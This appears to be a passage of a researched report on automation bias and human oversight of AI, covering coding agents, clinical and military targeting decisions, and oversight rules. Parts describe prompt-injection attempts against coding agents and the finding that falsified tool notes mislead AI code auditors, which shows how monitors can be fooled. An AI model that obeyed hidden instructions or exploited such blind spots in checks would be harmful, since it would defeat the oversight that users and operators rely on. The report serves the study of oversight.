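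Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline, which "learned carelessness" predicts, appeared within a single session.

Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI program that reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Human testers caught six that it missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943, so human review at this level of attention added almost nothing.

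The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke, so developers working on a real product may do better. Anthropic also published the results to justify making automatic review the default, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to do poorly. But automatic review also did better in the company's records of real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

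The new default will also make later figures harder to interpret. Until August 2026, users who stopped approving each action had usually chosen to, but many will now do so because they left the default setting unchanged.

### How far these settings resemble combat

| | Hospital scans | Driving | Coding agents | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on errors | Weeks or years later, often never | Immediate after a crash | Minutes for a failed test, perhaps never for a leak | Often months later, or never |
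| Ability to undo | Sometimes, with a second scan or examination | None after a crash | Usually for edited files, not for leaked data | None after a strike |
| Adversary | None | None | Sometimes | Always |
| Pace | Usually hours | Seconds | The user can make the agent wait | Seconds in missile defence, longer for most fixed targets |

Of the three settings, hospitals are most like combat in the feedback people get on their decisions. A radiologist who wrongly accepts an AI's flag may never learn of the mistake, and neither may an officer who approves the wrong building as a target. A developer whose program crashes knows within minutes that a command was wrong and can adjust her trust in the AI.

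Whether it is careless to accept a change without checking it depends partly on how easily the change can be undone. In the checking rule, L, the loss from accepting a mistake, is very small when the mistake takes a minute to reverse, so a developer who approves routine edits without checking them may be using her time well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. No strike is comparable to a routine edit, so the 97 percent figure does not estimate how many targets officers would approve. The fall in vigilance over a long session is more likely to apply to officers, because it depends on repetition and not on whether mistakes are reversible.

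Coding agents face adversaries who hide instructions in web pages and files, hoping the agent will obey them. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 attempts of this kind against each of three recent Claude models with automatic review, and none succeeded. But the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model. An enemy in wartime can watch which decoys draw fire and adapt. If the enemy knows that human reviewers accept nearly every label the software assigns, it needs to fool only the software.

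The agent lets users take as long as they like before it runs a command, and officers can usually take their time with a fixed target too. Most testers still approved a command that they should have rejected after reading it for a few seconds. Giving officers more time per target may achieve little if they have stopped reading by the fiftieth target.

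## Tests of remedies, and the rules that require human oversight

Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command although they had no time limit. More time would not help such reviewers unless something also made them check what they were approving. Designers and trainers have tried various ways to do this, but each takes extra time or staff, or makes people ignore more good advice. Few have tested their remedies under time pressure.

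### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept a machine's answer. Doctors already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with AI advice. The study showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three meals out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice before seeing it, which they could then revise.

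| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people working alone still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also relied less on good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent. At those rates, forcing raises total accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI is wrong one time in 20, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points, though a commander might still accept that loss to avoid the worst mistakes.

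Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and her co-authors also found that forcing helped such people less, so it may be least effective for the reviewers who need it most. People also tend to dislike forcing, although a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate more friction than consumers do.

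Answering before seeing the AI's advice still reduces over-reliance under a deadline, but it adds more time than it does without one. In the alien puzzles of Swaroop and colleagues, people with a timer followed less of the poor advice if they had to answer first, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 and scored about the same. Without the timer, answering first added only 3 seconds per puzzle. At the timed rates, someone who answered first would finish about 65 puzzles an hour instead of 88 and follow about 12 pieces of poor advice instead of 21. A unit that had to finish all 88 would need a third more staff.

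Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested late AI advice on 35 trauma clinicians. In 12 simulated cases of injured children, the clinicians worked against a countdown clock to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases, a display summarised the facts as a recorded voice reported them, then added an AI recommendation for each decision at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

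The clinicians had usually made up their minds by the time the advice appeared, so the timing worked as cognitive forcing although nobody had told them to decide first. They abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice in only 2 of 31 decisions, but they corrected a wrong answer after seeing right advice in only 15 of 66. In a third of all decisions, they had moved on before the advice arrived.

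Clinicians were more accurate with the summary and recommendations together than without AI, and they were no slower. Mastrianni and colleagues could not separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the summary. The deadline may also have been lenient, since the clinicians ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. Even so, this is the best evidence that experts under time pressure can use late advice without deferring to it. An air-defence display could similarly show the radar track and flight plan first and the label "hostile" several seconds later.

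### Explanations and stated confidence

Designers add explanations so that people can see where a machine's reasoning went wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. If software explains that it labelled an aircraft hostile because the aircraft was sending no airliner signal, an analyst can confirm that in seconds. A paragraph of reasoning would help her much less if she could check it only by repeating the software's work.

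An explanation can also increase reliance just by being present. Buçinca and her co-authors describe evidence that people treat explanations as a general sign of the AI's competence instead of reading each one. According to *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations made users overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

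*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the volunteers 76 percent. The tutors still did better when the relevant text was highlighted, but when the AI gave written reasoning instead, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This suggests that plausible prose can reduce the advantage of expertise, which is worrying for intelligence staff who now read reports drafted by chatbots.

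Explanations are unlikely to work well under a deadline. They take time to read, and someone who skips the content may still be reassured that an explanation is there. The explanations most likely to work are those an analyst can check at a glance.

Stated confidence suits hurried work better, because people can use it to choose what to check in the little time they have. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and an analyst has time to check only 25. If she picks at random, she will check two or three of the wrong ones on average. If the software marks 20 labels as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones, she can check all 20 and five others.

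The benefit of showing uncertainty depends on whether the software reports it when it is likely to be wrong. If an authoritative database wrongly lists a building as military, software that relies on it will probably report high confidence. People also have to act on the warnings. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a notice when the AI was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only its explanation.

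*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research on coloured highlights that marked low confidence, omissions and disputed claims in a text. The highlights slowed readers enough to encourage them to read critically. Readers skimmed when there were too few interruptions, but too many burdened them unnecessarily. If a display marked half of all targets as doubtful, officers would soon learn to ignore the marks.

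### Training with machines that fail

Training is attractive for fast work because it uses none of the time available for a decision. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the software's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Some people still followed wrong diagnoses, so the training reduced complacency but did not remove the risk.

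Telling people about failures is easier than letting them experience some. In a fictitious medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reported that warnings reduced how much people adopted a biased AI's mistakes. But the students in the simulated cockpit followed most of their aid's wrong directions even though they knew it was fallible. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These results are compatible if training reduces the error rate but many errors remain.

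Deadlines also affect trained professionals. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists received AI advice while estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, they averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The measure does not distinguish good advice from bad, so some of the increase may have been sensible.

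Bainbridge's suggestion of regular periods of manual work may have a side effect. Swaroop and colleagues found that, in the alien puzzles without a timer, people who received AI advice only some of the time were more likely to follow poor advice that came with the puzzle than people who always received advice. They seem to have valued the advice more because it was scarce. The difference disappeared under time pressure. Manual practice may still be the only way to keep a skill, but it will not necessarily make people more sceptical of the software when it comes back on.

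An armed force could also plant errors during ordinary work, much as airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Reviewers would not know whether a wrong label was a test, and their commander would learn how many of the planted errors they catch. The force would need a reliable way to remove the planted targets from the system before anyone could act on them, because the Patriot shootings show that an order that seems harmless to the person giving it can launch a missile.

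### Accountability and a second reviewer

People who expect to justify a decision have more reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found less automation bias among participants held accountable for overall performance or for accuracy. In the checking rule, accountability raises L, the loss from accepting a wrong label, because the person also faces consequences for the error.

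The effect depends on which decisions people have to justify. Some of the trauma clinicians feared that ignoring the AI could lead to legal trouble or damage their colleagues' trust in them. One surgical trainee expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. An officer who must write a paragraph for every rejection and nothing for an approval will approve more. Requiring a reason for both would remove that bias, but it would at least double the paperwork, since approvals are usually far more common.

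Holding a reviewer accountable also doesn't give her information she lacks. If the only image on her screen is out of date, holding her responsible for the result will mostly make her a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that adding a second person did not reduce omission errors (missing problems the automation did not announce) or commission errors (following its wrong directions). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors, but not omission errors, for both two-person crews and people working alone.

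Crew members in the same cockpit see the same screen, and each may rely on the other to check it. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 60 percent of errors alone. Together they will miss 16 percent if they work independently, but 40 percent, as many as one reviewer would, if the second simply approves what the first has passed. A headquarters can get the benefit of a second reviewer by hiding each reviewer's decision from the other. This doubles the staff time but doesn't have to delay the strike, because both can work at the same time.

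### Deliberate pauses

Making people wait is the simplest form of cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between their 30-second wait and the two more elaborate designs, though their groups were so small that they could have missed one. They expected people to form their own answer while waiting, but an officer with 200 targets left may use the time for something else, such as e-mail.

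A 30-second pause equals 4 percent of a 14-minute review and 35 percent of an 86-second one, and a missile 20 seconds away would hit before it ended. For 1,000 fixed targets, such pauses would add a little over eight officer-hours. Pauses therefore suit cases in which commanders have created the time shortage themselves, though commanders could also allow a longer review in those cases. A pause is most useful when it gives new information time to arrive, such as a satellite image or an answer from another unit. The five-second halt in the flash crash probably worked that way.

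### Using AI to check AI

Anthropic's automatic reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, and software does not get bored. If machines check better than tired people, a second AI might reduce over-reliance on the first, though it may also rely too heavily on its sources.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with language models that look for security flaws in code. The models received each piece of code with notes from a conventional analysis tool. The researchers falsified some of the notes, either marking a safety check as missing when it was present (a *false alarm*) or marking it as present when it was missing (a *false assurance*). The study covered 11 model configurations and more than 16,000 audits.

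False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised it for some models because the model looked for the check and found it. False assurances did mislead some models. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64 percent when they were falsely reassuring. Of seven further models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances at least as often as false alarms in the main set, but false assurances misled it in a later set.

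The models seem to have failed mostly because they did not check the claims. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim against the code in a separate step, it refuted about three-quarters of each kind. This resembles the attentional theory of human complacency, in which an operator can recognise an error but has stopped looking for it.

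Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting the assurances as "claims to verify" raised detection from 64 to 82 percent in one set of code, but a second set showed no clear gain. Having the model audit the code before it saw the notes, as a person might decide before seeing a machine's advice, did little against false assurances. The best remedy was to check the tool's claims in a separate step and then show the auditor which ones the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54 to 66 percent with no loss when the notes were true, but it doubled the number of calls to the model. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

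The study concerns short pieces of code, and nobody knows whether the same asymmetry holds for targeting. If it does, a checking AI would examine a note that a building might be a school but pass over a database entry that lists it as a military site. Designers would need to direct the checker to entries that suggest a target is legitimate.

A checker also needs its own source of information. Suppose it can detect 80 percent of errors when it has independent data, but 60 percent of all errors come from a database it shares with the first system. It can then catch at most 80 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 32 percent of all errors.

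### Re-checking targets after Minab

After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command turned to AI for part of the remedy. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (September 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven on dozens of changes to the software. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

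These changes address the best-documented cause of the strike, an out-of-date description that nobody compared with recent evidence. Public information is useful because it does not come from the database that was wrong. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so an entry that one analyst has found to be false will mislead the next user unless somebody changes it.

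Neither the military nor Palantir has published a test of the new checks, so this example of the workload they would create is hypothetical. Suppose one target in 200 on a list of 13,000 is wrongly described, for a total of 65, and the software flags 80 percent of these (52) and 5 percent of the correctly described ones (647). Analysts would then have about 700 flags to review, of which about one in 13 would be a real error. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 117 hours, or about four hours a day for a month. That is much less time than reviewing the whole list would take, and each flag would give analysts a reason to examine that target.

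In this example, the software fails to flag 13 wrong targets. Officers may examine those targets less carefully than before because the software has checked them and found nothing. The new checks could therefore reduce commission errors but increase omission errors, and only planted errors would show which effect is larger. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence will cause deadly mistakes.

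### What the rules require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, training and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and its wording allows missile defences that fire by themselves, where waiting for a person could be fatal.

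The directive does not cover Maven because Maven is not a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They believe policymakers have paid such software little attention on the assumption that it preserved human judgement. The directive requires special scrutiny for a missile that selects its own target, but not for software that recommends 1,000 targets to an officer, even if the officer approves nearly all of them.

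Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one accountable person for each engagement, keep readable records of the software's reasoning, and have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. At ten minutes for each of six stages, reviewing 13,000 targets would take 13,000 hours, or 54 officers working eight hours a day for a month. An army that thinks the reviews matter could assign that many officers, but without them the rule would produce six quick approvals instead of one.

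Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, with allies agreeing now on which judgements stay with people. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. No fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question, because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local community against it. This judgement is a good candidate to reserve for people, though it also takes time.

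The international text closest to the psychological research is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". There is some evidence that training helps, including the West Point cadets' low rate of following bad advice, but that comparison could not show that training was the cause. Either a lecture on automation bias or weeks of practice with failing software would satisfy the clause, although the evidence for practice is better.

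The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a promise to develop new rules within two years. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether any new measures will be binding. All 128 parties to the underlying convention must consent, so some observers suggest moving the negotiations elsewhere. The talks concern weapons that can identify and engage targets with varying degrees of autonomy. Depending on its wording, even a strong treaty might not cover systems like Maven or Lavender, where a person approves the system's recommendations.

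Days earlier, the US and Chinese presidents had discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account, which says that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies what the person must be able to see or how long they must have, so an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man counts as involved.

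The European Union's AI Act addresses psychology more specifically than the other rules. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately verify a match, which should reduce errors if their judgments are independent. Awareness is a weaker standard, since the pilots in the engine-fire simulation knew not to rely on the message alone and still shut down an engine.

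The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would cover a system that screens job applicants but not one used only to select military targets. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

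### Whether a required human protects anyone

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, and when the software fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

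Green wrote about civilian government, but the argument closely fits military statements too. Officials answered questions about the Iran campaign by insisting that humans approved the strikes, which is true of almost any system that isn't fully autonomous. In Anthropic's test, human approval added almost nothing to the automatic check, which supports Green's claim about people's ability to oversee AI.

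Defenders of the requirement can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. A named person who must approve a strike can refuse, and a court or an inquiry can ask why she didn't. Kahn insists that people remain responsible when they delegate to machines, and that requires an identifiable person to hold responsible. Officials were able to stop the boarding of the Chinese ship because the operation still needed human decisions after the chatbot's mistake. If the software had had authority to act, they would not have had that chance. Removing reviewers because they catch few errors would let through the few they would have caught.

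The reply is convincing about keeping someone who can stop a strike, but weaker on responsibility. A commander who sets the pace and the number of reviewers has much more control over the outcome than a junior officer approving the five-hundredth recommendation of the day, who has very little, yet their signatures look equally valid in a file. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to name one accountable person per engagement would help only if that person could slow the work down.

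Rather than simply remove the human, Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as promised. A public body would then decide whether to allow it. Armed forces would resist public review of a targeting system, but a legislature's committee or an inspector with security clearance could review it in secret. Even with this secrecy, the evidence is easier to obtain than it may seem. A headquarters could run an exercise at the pace planned for war, plant wrong targets among right ones, and report how many of the wrong ones its reviewers caught. None of the rules described above requires that test.
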